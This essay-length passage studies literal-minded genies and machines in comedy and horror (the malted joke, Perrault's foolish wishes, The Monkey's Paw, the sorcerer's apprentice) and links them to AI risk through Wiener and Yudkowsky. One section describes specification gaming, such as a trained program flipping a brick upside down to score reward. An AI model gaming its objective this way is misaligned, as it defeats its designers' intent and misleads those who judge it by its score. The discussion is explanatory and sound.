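# Literal-minded machines in comedy, and what the laughter did for the understanding of AI risk

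## Why a misread instruction is funny

A stock character in comedy is the servant who follows the literal words of an instruction and ignores what the master evidently meant. The servant may be a fool, a spirit in a bottle, a robot or a computer program. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a similar failure in real systems, and they often explain it to the public with comic stories. Whether those stories helped people understand the danger or only made it look silly depends partly on why people laugh at a misread instruction.

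A short joke can serve as the test case. A man says to a genie, "Make me a malted," meaning a milkshake with malted milk powder. The genie replies, "Poof, you're a malted."

The joke depends on an ambiguous verb. In *A very old joke*, the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2013) explains that some English verbs take two noun phrases in a row, and that the pair can have more than one meaning. "Make me a malted" can mean "make a malted for me" or "make me into a malted", and "Call me a taxi" works the same way. *Make Me a Sandwich*, by the linguist Neal Whitman, explains the grammar of another version. On the ordinary reading, "make" behaves like "give" or "send", so "me" is the person who benefits and the sandwich is the thing made. On the magical reading, it behaves like "elect" in "elect someone president", so "me" is the thing acted upon and the sandwich is what it becomes. Both readings are grammatical,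 so the sentence alone can't prove the genie wrong.

Careful rewording doesn't remove the ambiguity entirely, either. "Make a sandwich for me" rules out the misreading the joke depends on but allows a smaller one. Whitman notes that "for me" can also mean "in my place", as when a busy parent asks someone else to make the sandwich for a child's lunch.

### Surprise and its resolution

Most philosophers and psychologists who write about humour now favour some form of incongruity theory, the view that we laugh when something clashes with what we expected, usually in a way that then makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* traces the theory to the eighteenth century. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that laughter comes from a strained expectation that suddenly turns into nothing. One of his examples is a man who is astonished to see ale foam out of a bottle. Asked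 why, the man says he is not surprised that it came out, but wonders how anyone got it in. In the malted joke, the listener waits for a drink, and suddenly there is no drink and no one to drink it. Kant thought that the understanding gains nothing from this and that the pleasure is bodily, a healthy shaking of the insides. If Kant's account were complete, a joke about a genie could hardly teach anyone anything.

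Arthur Schopenhauer, in 1818 and again in 1844, instead placed the clash between a general concept and the particular thing that someone has filed under it. In one of his examples, prison guards let a convict join their card game, catch him cheating, and throw him out. They followed the rule that one turns out bad companions and forgot that he was a prisoner. This is closer to the trouble with machines than the milkshake is, because the rule is good and the case falls under it, yet by applying it the guards release a man they were supposed to hold. The genie's act also fits the description "making me a malted", although no one who wanted a drink would accept it as an instance.

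In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls turned the idea into a two-stage procedure. *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (Ritchie, 1999) lays it out as a series of steps. The listener predicts what is coming as the joke goes along. If the ending matches the prediction, the listener is not surprised and does not laugh. If it clashes, the listener looks for what Suls called a cognitive rule, which can be a fact, a definition or a bit of logic, that makes the ending follow after all. The listener laughs if they find the rule and is only puzzled if they don't. Suls's example is O'Riley, on trial for armed robbery, who hears the jury acquit him and asks whether that means he can keep the money. The question makes no sense until the listener realizes that O'Riley committed the robbery.

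Suls's model doesn't require a double meaning in the set-up, but the malted joke has one. Ritchie describes a rival model, "surprise disambiguation", that suits the joke better. The set-up has two interpretations, but one is so obvious that the audience doesn't notice the other. The punchline then conflicts with the obvious interpretation and fits the hidden one. In both models the listener has to work something out, in this case the second thing the instruction could have meant. This counts in favour of the joke as a teaching device, because anyone who laughs at the genie has just checked a request for a reading the speaker never intended, which people seldom do with their own requests.

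The linguist Victor Raskin gave the best-known linguistic version in 1985. It is based on scripts, which are what people know about a familiar kind of situation and what normally happens in it. *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (Krikmann, 2006) reports his main hypothesis that a text carries a joke if it is compatible, fully or in part, with two opposed scripts. Raskin's favourite example is a joke in which a patient with a bad chest whispers at the door, asking whether the doctor is at home. "No," whispers the doctor's young and pretty wife. "Come right in." Whispering fits both bronchitis and adultery, so the scripts of visiting a doctor and visiting a lover overlap there. In the malted joke, the scripts of ordering a drink and magical transformation overlap in the request itself. They are clearly opposed, because the customer who orders the drink in the first script becomes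 the drink in the second.

There are good objections to these models. Oring argues in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies* (2019) that Raskin's followers never adequately defined overlap and opposition, and that the two together are not enough to identify a joke. Ritchie makes a related complaint about surprise disambiguation. Every step in it except the last would describe a simple misunderstanding equally well, and many misunderstandings aren't funny. A waiter who brings the wrong soup, for example, has also followed a hidden reading of the order. The models explain fairly well how the second meaning reaches the listener, but they explain much less about why the listener enjoys it.

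### The inference the genie leaves out

A soda clerk would have known what the man wanted. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people know such things. Its central term is implicature, which means what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words, relying on the listener's cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a simple example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan learns that she is not coming, though she never says so.

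Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this by treating conversation as a joint activity. Each person expects the other to contribute what its purpose requires at that moment, which Grice called the Cooperative Principle. Its more specific maxims are to give enough information but not too much, say what you believe to be true, be relevant, and be clear. Grice thought people have the same expectations of actions. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later.

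With that in hand one can write out the reasoning the genie skips:

- The man spoke in order to get something he wants.
- People who ask for a malted generally want to drink it.
- A man who has become a malted cannot drink one, or want anything further.
- So he cannot have meant the reading on which he changes into the drink, and must have meant the other.

A human listener works out what a speaker means so fast that it does not feel like reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?" People respond by closing the door, although a yes or no would answer the literal question.

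By Grice's own definitions, the genie's mistake comes a step before implicature, in working out what the man said. Grice discusses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice", which may mean that someone has a bad habit or a trapped hand, and holds that choosing between the two is part of establishing what the speaker said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Grice defined implicature for statements, so the term doesn't cover orders and requests, though they work in many similar ways.

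A genie could also fail only at implicature, which, in the broad sense that suits both genies and machines, covers everything a speaker leaves to the listener's good sense. Suppose the genie gets the grammar right and makes the man a malted, but leaves it on another continent, serves it next March, or makes it without a glass. The man didn't specify a place, a time or a glass because no human listener would have needed telling. Most of the comic servants' mistakes are of this kind.

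Grice's critics give reasons to doubt that somebody could write the good sense down as a set of rules for the genie. A person who says that some athletes smoke usually implies that not all of them do. The maxims seem to yield this result, because the speaker could have made the stronger claim and did not. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same reasoning yields the conclusion that it is false that several athletes smoke, which speakers hardly ever imply. The derivation looks convincing because we already knew the answer. Similarly, to know what the man who asked for a malted meant, a listener has to know about thirst, milkshakes and people's wish to stay alive, and no maxim supplies that knowledge.

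Today's language models have learned a good deal of it from text. In August 2025 a blogger asked three chatbots why the malted joke is funny (UCLA Faculty Association, *Be careful what you wish for*, 2025). Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified the double meaning of "make". xAI's Grok wrongly placed the pun on "malted", citing the barley used in beer and whiskey, but it also described the literal twist. All three correctly interpreted the man's request as one for a milkshake, so it is debatable whether a capable AI would misread him at all.

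Their answers also differ on whether the genie misunderstands on purpose, which the joke leaves open. Gemini says it does, Copilot says it merely takes the phrase literally, and Grok allows for either. The result is the same milkshake whether the genie cannot work out what the man wants or works it out and does not care. The difference matters because explaining the request more carefully helps only in the first case.

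Krikmann reports Raskin's view that joking is a special mode of communication, separate from sincerely giving information. A listener who does not expect a joke first tries to take the words seriously, fails, and then switches to the joking mode. Teller and listener then cooperate again, but under different maxims. The teller has to give only as much information as the joke needs, and to say only what is true in the world of the joke. So when people hear a warning as a joke, they have, for the moment, stopped treating what they hear as a report about the world.

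### Who is being rigid

In *Laughter*, the philosopher Henri Bergson (1900) describes a man who runs along the street, stumbles and falls. Passers-by laugh, but Bergson thinks they would not if they supposed the man had suddenly decided to sit down. The man needed to change his movement, and his muscles kept doing what they had been doing. Bergson then describes a man of exact habits whose belongings a prankster has tampered with. He dips his pen in the inkstand and it comes out muddy. He sits down on what he takes for a solid chair and lands on the floor. Bergson finds both men laughable because they show a "mechanical inelasticity" where one expects the alertness of a living person. He argues that society needs its members to keep adjusting to one another, and that laughter is a small penalty for acting automatically.

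People often reduce Bergson's theory to the formula that we laugh at the mechanical encrusted on the living. Ford, in *Life's Joke*, objects that the formula is only one branch of Bergson's inquiry, which also covers comic situations (such as the snowball, where a trifling cause grows into a huge result) and comic character. The formula is enough to explain the malted joke, because the genie mechanically follows the words of the request, whereas a living waiter would adapt to what the customer wanted.

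Robots and computers are a problem for Bergson, though. In his theory, the laugh depends on meeting stiffness where one expected suppleness, and people expect machines to be stiff. A computer that takes its instructions literally is behaving the way most people suppose computers behave, so it is hard to see why anyone would be surprised.

Bergson himself suggests an answer when he claims, at the start of his text, that nothing is comic outside the human sphere. We laugh at an animal because we see a human look in it, and at a hat because of the shape people have given it. A robot in a comedy talks, takes orders and has a name, so the audience assumes it can see what somebody wants, as people ordinarily can, and its stiffness surprises them after all. If this is right, a literal-minded machine should get funnier as its manner gets more human, and a fluent chatbot should be funnier than a thermostat.

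The stiff party could also be the master. The man in the joke used the words that have always worked on waiters and ignored whom he was talking to. That makes him like the man with the muddy pen, who carried on from habit after someone had changed the circumstances. The genie is then only an obstacle, like a stone he trips over. Bergson allows for this reading too, since a lifeless object can be funny because of how people use it.

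Whitman's column contains slight evidence for the second reading. A listener, whom Whitman calls Nora, wrote in about her husband, who answers every request for a sandwich with "Poof! You're a sandwich!" and a wave of the hands. She sometimes finds this hilarious, but at other times it makes her feel stupid, and she eventually more or less banned it. She evidently thinks the joke makes fun of the way she asked.

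What an audience learns from the joke depends on whether it is laughing at the machine or at the machine's master. People who laugh at the machine learn that machines are stupid, and may reasonably expect the problem to go away as machines get smarter. AI safety researchers would much rather teach the lesson that comes from laughing at the master, which is that people's instructions depend on a great deal that they leave unstated.

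The older superiority theory is about who gets laughed at. Thomas Hobbes held in 1651 that laughter is "sudden glory", the pleasure of noticing that one is better off than somebody else, or than one used to be. On this view, the listener enjoys feeling cleverer than the genie or the man. As a general theory it has not lasted well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Francis Hutcheson's 1750 reply that people laugh at odd figures of speech without comparing themselves to anyone, and that a gentleman in a coach who sees ragged beggars feels better off than they are but has no wish to laugh. The theory still describes one way of hearing the malted joke, but that way of hearing it doesn't help a warning, because people who look down on a machine have little reason to fear it.

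### When the same event stops being funny

Watson thinks the main theories of humour deal with different aspects of it and do not really compete. That seems right, but none of the theories discussed so far explains why nobody minds that the man in the joke is dead, or as good as dead. If he had a name and a daughter who watched it happen, the story would be horror, even though the request, the two readings and the moment of understanding would be the same.

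Writers on comedy noticed early that incongruity is not always funny. Aristotle defined the ridiculous as a mistake that is neither painful nor destructive. James Beattie, the first philosopher to use the word "incongruous" in analysing humour, added in 1779 that we do not laugh when the incongruity comes with an emotion "of greater authority", such as fear, pity or disgust. Søren Kierkegaard thought that comedy and tragedy rest on the same contradiction, which is comic and painless when we have a way out in mind, and tragic when we see none. All three remarks are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which counts the failure to address this as a flaw in several older incongruity theories.

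The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argued in *Benign Violations* (2010) that people laugh at benign violations, which are things that seem wrong and harmless at the same time. The violation can be of a moral rule, manners, grammar or someone's physical safety, as long as things are not as the person thinks they should be. The person must also see the situation as acceptable, or they will be upset rather than amused.

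McGraw and Warren proposed three conditions that can make a violation benign: another norm permits the act, the person cares little about the norm it breaks, or the event is distant, whether in time, in space or because it is imaginary. They tested the idea in five experiments on moral violations, which psychologists had mostly linked to disgust. In one scenario, a church raffled off a Hummer SUV to attract members. People who did not go to church were more likely to be amused than churchgoers, who had more of a stake in what churches do. Across the studies, benign violations tended to amuse people as well as disgust them.

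The malted joke clearly meets all three conditions. The genie did what the sentence says, so his act is correct by the norm of grammar. The listener has no attachment to a man who has no name and exists for one line. The death also feels distant, because genies are not real and the man turns into a milkshake in a single "poof". If the audience got to know the man, or the genie were replaced by a machine they have at home, the joke would begin to lose these conditions one by one. A misread instruction is not funny at all if the story is set last week in a hospital in the listener's town. Bergson wrote that comedy needs "a momentary anesthesia of the heart" in the listener.

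Nora's sandwich is an example of the same process on a small scale. Her husband's joke was word for word the same each time, but whether it felt harmless to her changed.

This makes comedy an awkward way to warn people, because the machine's mistake has to seem harmless while they laugh, and the warning is that it is not. Comedy does not necessarily make people complacent. McGraw and Warren's participants could be amused and disgusted by the same thing, so people can laugh at an event without thinking it is fine. But a comic writer has to make the harm feel distant to get the laugh, and it may still feel distant to the audience afterward.

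The theory has its own weakness, because "violation" and "benign" can both be interpreted broadly. Once people have laughed, an observer can nearly always find some norm that was broken and some reason it felt safe. The theory is stronger when it predicts how a change to a story will affect the reaction. If a story already gets laughs, making the harm nearer or more believable should at some point turn the laughter into alarm.

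### The same form in AI systems

Two terms from AI research describe what the genie does. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that differ from what its makers or users intended. Specification gaming is a narrower term for meeting the stated objective or score in a way that defeats its purpose. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind collected cases of it in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the program for the height of the red brick's bottom face, reasonably assuming that this face would be high up if the brick was on top of another. The program earned the reward by flipping the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom face, instead of stacking it on the blue one.

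The likeness to the malted is exact enough to state formally. Let *W* be the set of outcomes that satisfy a request as worded, and *M* the set of outcomes that satisfy it as meant. A good waiter picks an outcome in both. The man turned into a milkshake is in *W* but not in *M*, and so are the upside-down brick and the result when Schopenhauer's guards threw out their bad companion.

The genie and the program get there in different ways. The joke gives no reason for the genie's choice, and a different genie would have poured a drink. A program in training tries many things and keeps what scores well. If an outcome outside *M* scores as high as the intended one and is easier to reach, training tends to find it. This requires no ill will, and it becomes more likely as the search becomes more thorough.

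There is usually no pun either. "Height of the bottom face of the red brick" has one meaning, and the program's behaviour matched it, but the designers had written down something other than what they wanted. Misalignment in general need not involve wording at all. A system could correctly register what its users meant and still pursue some other aim it picked up in training. The malted joke illustrates specification gaming well but gives little idea of that wider problem.

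The likeness also does not extend to the audience. According to The Non Sequitur, a blog about arguments and fallacies, this kind of joke requires an audience that can detect the ambiguity and see how both interpretations are reasonable. Its example is a reporter who told the Dalai Lama a joke in which the Dalai Lama walks into a pizza shop and says, "Make me one with everything." The joke failed. It works only for someone who hears both a pizza order and a wish for union with the universe.

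When a real system games its objective, there may be nobody who sees both the wording of the instruction and its purpose. The program has only the score. The designers know what they intended, and may take a high score as a sign that they got it. Unlike in a joke, no sudden, absurd result reveals the mistake. The failure becomes a funny story only once somebody has looked at what the program was doing, noticed the mismatch, and found the damage small enough to laugh about. The failures that people share as jokes therefore leave out the ones that did serious harm and the ones that nobody has noticed yet.

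## Three wishes: the sausage on the nose and the monkey's paw

Two well-known stories share a plot. A household of modest means gets three wishes. The first is for something small, the second makes matters worse, and the third undoes the second. The French writer Charles Perrault told it in the 1690s as a farce about a sausage, and the English writer W. W. Jacobs in 1902 as a horror story about a dead son. *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002) collects tales of this kind from several countries and lists the two together.

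Perrault might not have minded the comparison. In *Souhaites Ridicules*, Fischer (2020) notes of a 1695 printing that Perrault dedicated the tale to a lady who understood that a story's beauty lies in how one tells it, not in its content.

Perrault's woodcutter complains that the gods never listen to him. Jupiter appears and promises to grant the first three wishes he utters. The woodcutter and his wife, Fanny in the English version that Ashliman prints, agree to sleep on it. Then he leans back by the fire with a drink and says he wishes they had a black pudding (a sausage, in other translations). One comes wriggling out of the hearth. Fanny, who had been thinking of gold and kingdoms, calls him a fool for so long that he loses his temper and wishes the pudding onto the end of her nose. He could still use his last wish to become a king, but his queen would have a pudding on her nose, so he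 lets her choose, and she prefers to have her own nose back.

In *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), Mr. and Mrs. White live with their grown son, Herbert. Sergeant-Major Morris, a friend back from India, shows them a dried monkey's paw and says that a holy man put a spell on it so that three men could each have three wishes. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. Morris has used his own three and won't describe them. He throws the paw on the fire, but Mr. White snatches it out. White can't think of anything he lacks, so at Herbert's suggestion he wishes for £200, enough to pay off the house. The next day a man comes from Herbert's employer to say that Herbert was caught in the machinery and killed. The firm admits no liability but offers £200 as compensation.

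Some days after the burial, Mrs. White makes her husband wish the boy alive again. After a long wait, somebody knocks. She runs down to open the door while her husband, who has seen what the machinery did to the body, gropes on the floor for the paw and makes the last wish. The knocking stops, and the road outside is empty.

| Tale | Words of the wish | What the wisher meant | What happened | Can anyone undo it? |
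|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrault, first | "I wish we had a black pudding at hand" | Very little; he was enjoying the fire | A pudding arrived at once | No need, since they could eat it |
| Perrault, second | "Would to heaven it hung at the end of her nose!" | To vent his anger | It grew onto her nose | Yes, with the third wish |
| Perrault, third | Perrault gives no exact words | To free his wife of it | Her nose was normal again | No need |
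| Jacobs, first | "I wish for two hundred pounds" | Money for the house | The firm paid £200 for Herbert's death | No |
| Jacobs, second | "I wish my son alive again" | Herbert as he used to be | Something knocked at the door | Yes, with the third wish |
| Jacobs, third | Jacobs gives no words | To send away whatever was outside | The knocking stopped | No, the wishes have run out |

### From farce to horror

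The two stories are more alike than they appear in the table. While Fanny is scolding him, Perrault's woodcutter nearly wishes himself a widower. If he had said it aloud, he would have had a dead wife and one wish left to bring her back, which is almost exactly the Whites' position after the funeral.

Jacobs begins "The Monkey's Paw" with comedy. His usual subjects were humorous and nautical, according to the publisher's description of *The Lady of the Barge*, and readers of the day knew him mainly as a humorist. Herbert tells his father to wish to be an emperor, because then he can't be henpecked, and later accompanies his father's wish for £200 with solemn chords on the piano. At breakfast Mrs. White asks how the money could hurt anyone, and Herbert suggests that it might drop on his father's head from the sky. Until the visitor arrives, a reader could still expect the wish to end as harmlessly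 as the one that put a sausage on a nose.

The stories differ most obviously in what the last wish can repair. Perrault's couple end up where they started. In a Swedish version, the pair are so relieved when the sausage comes off that they dance around the room. In "The Monkey's Paw", Mr. White's last wish cancels only the one before it, so he still has the money but his son is still dead. For Kierkegaard, a contradiction is comic when there is a way out, and in the sausage stories the last wish provides one.

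But reversibility can't be the whole explanation, because many people would probably still laugh if the pudding stayed on Fanny's nose for good, though the tale would be crueller. It also matters that the injury is undignified rather than painful, and that Fanny herself decides what to do about it. Herbert suggests the sum as a joke and has no choice in anything that follows, and the reader has got to know him over an evening before he dies.

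The stories also differ in how long they keep the reader waiting. Perrault's pudding appears almost as soon as the woodcutter has spoken, so the reader has no time to worry about the wish. Jacobs makes his readers wait a night and a morning for the £200. The visitor stops at the gate three times and walks on before he comes in, and then he picks a piece of cotton off his trousers. He says that Herbert is badly hurt but "not in any pain", and Mrs. White thanks God before she understands him. The second wish takes longer still. Nothing happens at first. The candle burns out, and White goes back to bed relieved that the paw has failed. His wife remembers that the cemetery is two miles away only after she hears the knocking.

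The remark about pain has the same form as the surprise disambiguation jokes that Ritchie described, and Mrs. White understands its hidden meaning a moment late. No one laughs, which is what the benign violation view would predict. The delay matters because it gives the reader time to work out what the visitor has come to say.

The person behind the magic is different too. Jupiter is generous, though a little sensitive to complaints, and he warns the woodcutter to take his time. The holy man meant the paw's wishes to go badly, because he made it to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it "did so to their sorrow". The woodcutter's pudding crawls out of the hearth, which is obviously magic. But Morris says that the paw's wishes come true so naturally that one could put them down to coincidence, and factories did kill people without magic, so White has to live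 without knowing whether he killed his son.

### The foolish wisher, the literal granter and the hostile granter

People say "be careful what you wish for" about at least three different failures. A foolish wisher gets what they meant to ask for and regrets it. A literal granter means no harm but carries out the words and ignores what the wisher evidently meant. A hostile granter looks for a way to interpret or carry out the wish that will cause harm.

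The clearest example of a foolish wisher in Ashliman's collection is a weaver in the *Panchatantra*, an Indian book of fables. A tree spirit offers him one wish, and on his wife's advice he asks for a second head and another pair of arms so that he can weave two cloths at once. The spirit gives him exactly what he asked for, and his neighbours take him for a demon and beat him to death. Better wording would not have saved him, because the wish itself was the mistake, and he had no second wish to undo it.

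The best example of a literal granter in the collection is a bawdy tale from the *1001 Nights*. A man learns that Heaven will answer three of his prayers, and at his wife's suggestion he asks for a larger penis. It becomes as big as a column, and he can neither sit nor stand. His wife protests that she never asked for anything so huge. He prays to be rid of it, and it disappears altogether. The third prayer restores what he had at the start. Each of the first two prayers left out an amount that any human listener would have filled in.

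Perrault's woodcutter belongs mostly with the weaver. His wishes fail more through haste and temper than through wording, since he wishes for a black pudding and gets a good one. But Jupiter also takes him somewhat literally. Having promised to grant the first three wishes the woodcutter uttered, Jupiter counts a casual remark over a drink and an angry curse on his wife's nose, though the woodcutter meant neither as a request.

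This is plainer in an Estonian version, where Loppi and Lappi have three days to prepare and spend them thinking hard about what to ask for. On the third evening Lappi says that the soup would taste even better with a sausage, and a sausage falls on the table. Their planning couldn't help them with a granter who doesn't know when someone is making a wish.

It is harder to tell whether the monkey's paw is indifferent or hostile. A literal granter who cared nothing for Herbert could have produced the £200 by killing him. But all three owners come to grief, as the holy man intended, which looks more like hostility. The first ended by wishing for death, Morris turns pale at the memory of his own wishes, and the Whites lose their son.

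The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone prone to foolish wishes needs time and good advice, while someone dealing with a literal granter needs to state the missing conditions or find a granter who already knows them. Nothing one says to a hostile granter will help, so the sensible course is to leave the paw on the fire, as Morris recommends.

### Wiener and the £200

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He retold Jacobs's story many times over fifteen years, and the lesson he drew from it sometimes changed.

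Wiener first used the monkey's paw in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay that the *New York Times* commissioned but never printed. A scholar found the draft in MIT's archives in 2012, and Markoff published excerpts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013). In the essay, Wiener wrote that machines will do what we ask of them and not "what we ought to ask them to do". He thought that people with as much power as they could want are more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. He offered the paw as a modern example of this old wisdom, with the trouble caused by the wisher's foolishness. According to Sueiro Bal, an archivist at New York Public Radio, Wiener also ended a 1950 lecture with the monkey's paw, after complaining about engineers who think no further than building the gadget.

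In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener misremembered the sum as £100 but usefully distinguished two kinds of decision-making machine. One that cannot learn is of the "Monkey's Paw type". It will be completely literal-minded, so its owners had better examine its rules before they rely on it. One that can learn is more like the djinnee whom a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *1001 Nights*, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have. He argued that bureaus, armies and corporations can also work as machines when they use human beings as cogs. Jacobs's story already contained a small example in the man who brings the Whites their £200 and asks them to understand that he is only the firm's servant and "merely obeying orders".

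By 1960, when the journal *Science* published his article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener was most worried about speed. He argued that bad results are likely whenever two agencies foreign to each other work together without fully communicating what they are trying to achieve. If the machine is too fast for people to intervene before it finishes, he wrote, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". His example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game don't match what a country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

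Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) gives the best-known explanation of the paw, which is that magic is "singularly literal-minded". If you ask for £200 and don't add that you would rather not have it at the cost of your son's life, "£200 you will get, whether your son lives or dies." Wiener also explained that people get away with vague wishes most of the time because they usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each stage with what they hoped for, and turn back if it looks wrong. They can't do that with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in an experimental self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

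Between the two books he changed his mind about learning, or at least his emphasis. In the earlier one, the literal-minded machines are those that cannot learn, but in the later one he expects automation to be literal-minded "in particular" when the devices learn. A machine that learns to win a game may find moves its designer never imagined, but it still chooses them only by the designer's definition of winning.

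Some of Wiener's readers objected to the word "genie." Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program Wiener often cited, replied: "A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic." Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the whole retort, in which Samuel adds that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who fears a hostile wish-granter, but it does little to address the danger of a literal one. A machine needs no will to take a wish literally, and if nothing comes out except what people put in, a condition they forgot to include will be missing from the result.

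Wiener partly invited the misunderstanding by his choice of story. He mentioned the holy man's purpose but then blamed the disaster on literal-mindedness, as though the purpose played no part. His retelling in *God and Golem, Inc.* also sends the son, Herbert, off to work before Morris starts talking, which removes Herbert's jokes, his piano playing and his suggestion of £200. This leaves a blameless couple and a wish that left something out, which suits Wiener's argument better than Jacobs's story does.

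### The Outcome Pump

Decades later, in *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor to the online forum Less Wrong remarked on how much of the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk. One of the forum's central texts on the subject was *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky recognizes three kinds of genies: those you can safely ask to do whatever you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He sorts them by how dangerous they are rather than by motive, so a powerful literal genie and a powerful hostile one end up in the same group.

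To take motive out of the story completely, he replaces the genie with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the user flips a fair coin, and heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Only 1 in 100 heads survives, compared with 99 in 100 tails, so the odds for tails go from 1:1 to 99:1. In general, if *p* is an outcome's ordinary probability and *r* is its probability of a reset, its final probability is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*).

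Now your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. The pump can't process English, so you hold up a photograph for its scanners to identify her and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. You press Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly carrying it far from the centre. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which you press it is almost certain to be reset. But a burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button, so that future counts as one without regrets.

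If you add a rule against explosions, your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. You could forbid that too, along with walls that crumble until there is no building for her to be inside, and rescue workers who carry out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky argues that such a list never ends. People reject the idea of blowing up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they hold a specific belief against it. They drop the plan so early that they don't notice having considered it.

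You want her to survive without being burned or terrified. You would accept the family dog's death to save her, but probably not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." If a genie shared all your standards, you could let it act without making a wish.

The example is slightly rigged in favour of the explosion, because the user asked for as much distance as possible. If the chance of a reset stopped falling once she was out on the pavement, the pump would favour the most likely ways of getting her there. A firefighter might well bring her out alive, but she might also be carried out dead. A better formula makes the spectacular disasters less likely, but the wish still leaves out the user's other values. Asking for a future in which you are satisfied doesn't help either, since a blow to the head might leave you satisfied.

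The same arithmetic applies to the monkey's paw. Because £200 is a fixed sum, every way of getting it scores the same, and only the ordinary probabilities matter. For an old couple with a son in a factory and no apparent rich relations, compensation for a fatal accident may have been one of the likelier ways to receive exactly £200 by the next day. Wiener's reading is therefore at least possible, since the holy man could have achieved his purpose with a device that had no malice.

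In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He says the essay is about how much one would have to get such an AI to want. This disagreement is one of several later disputes over what the genie comparison proves.

### Why the warnings took the horror version

Wiener wanted people to be careful before they switched a machine on, but a story in which they can undo everything afterwards gives them little reason to be. Perrault's third wish works like the handle in Wiener's car. Jacobs's third wish comes too late for Herbert, and the user in Yudkowsky's story dies before the Regret Button can help.

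A warning also needs a wish that sounds reasonable. Few readers of Perrault see themselves in a man who could have been a king and asked for a pudding, and they are likely to conclude that they would have done better. White asks in plain words for a modest sum that he can use. His wife asks how £200 could hurt him, and a sensible person would ask Wiener the same question about an automatic factory. It probably also helped that machinery kills Herbert and that his employer pays compensation.

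Comic writers, by contrast, want a fool the audience can feel superior to and a disaster that clears up by the end. Slap Happy Larry's *Short Story Study The Foolish Wishes by Charles Perrault* describes wasted wishes, especially wishes for food, as a common device in modern comedies.

Yudkowsky's essay combines horror and comedy. People die in it, but the timing is that of a farce. The explosion comes just as the user is looking around for a fire engine, and the beam that lands on the user is slapstick. A later retelling for general readers, *Value Is Complex and Fragile*, explains the same problem with a cake recipe that has to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, recommends treating tales about literal genies as illustrations rather than arguments, and points out that some dangerous failures would make dull stories.

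The holy man is a drawback of the horror version because he can make the paw seem evil. Readers who remember it that way may look for evil in the machine and feel reassured when an engineer tells them there is none. The bawdy tale from the *1001 Nights* would have made Wiener's point about literal-mindedness without any malice. But he could hardly have told it in *Science*, and the man in it gets everything back.

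## The sorcerer's apprentice and runaway escalation

In the wish tales, nothing new goes wrong until somebody makes another wish. The pudding on Fanny's nose gets no bigger while the couple argue. But in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a single order keeps running. The apprentice uses borrowed magic to make a household object fetch water, finds that he can't stop it, and splits it with an axe, which leaves him with two. The story is a model of escalation, in which each step, or each attempt at repair, makes the next problem larger.

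### From one pestle to hundreds of brooms

The story goes back at least to Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a second-century satire in which elderly philosophers tell supernatural stories to a sceptic called Tychiades. In the 1905 English translation, Eucrates recalls travelling up the Nile with an Egyptian magician, Pancrates, who persuaded him to leave his servants behind. At each inn, Pancrates dressed up a broom or a pestle and spoke a spell that made it draw water and cook dinner. He refused to share the spell, so Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard it.

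The next day, while Pancrates was at the market, Eucrates turned a pestle into a water-carrier. When it had filled the pitcher, he told it to become a pestle again, but it kept fetching water until the house was flooded. He cut it in two, and both halves picked up pitchers. Pancrates came home, turned them back into wood, and left his pupil for good. When one of the guests asks whether Eucrates can still do the trick, he says he can bring the pestle to life but not turn it back, so he would flood the house again.

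Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* drops the dinner guests and the sceptic of the earlier version, and the apprentice narrates nearly the whole story as it happens. He wants a bath, so he gives an old broom two legs and a head and has it fetch water. When the tub is full, he has forgotten the word that turns it back into a broom. He pleads with it, calls it spiteful, and complains about the look on its face. He splits it with an axe and announces that he can breathe freely, but both halves stand up, ready for work. The master returns and sends the brooms into the corner in a few short lines.

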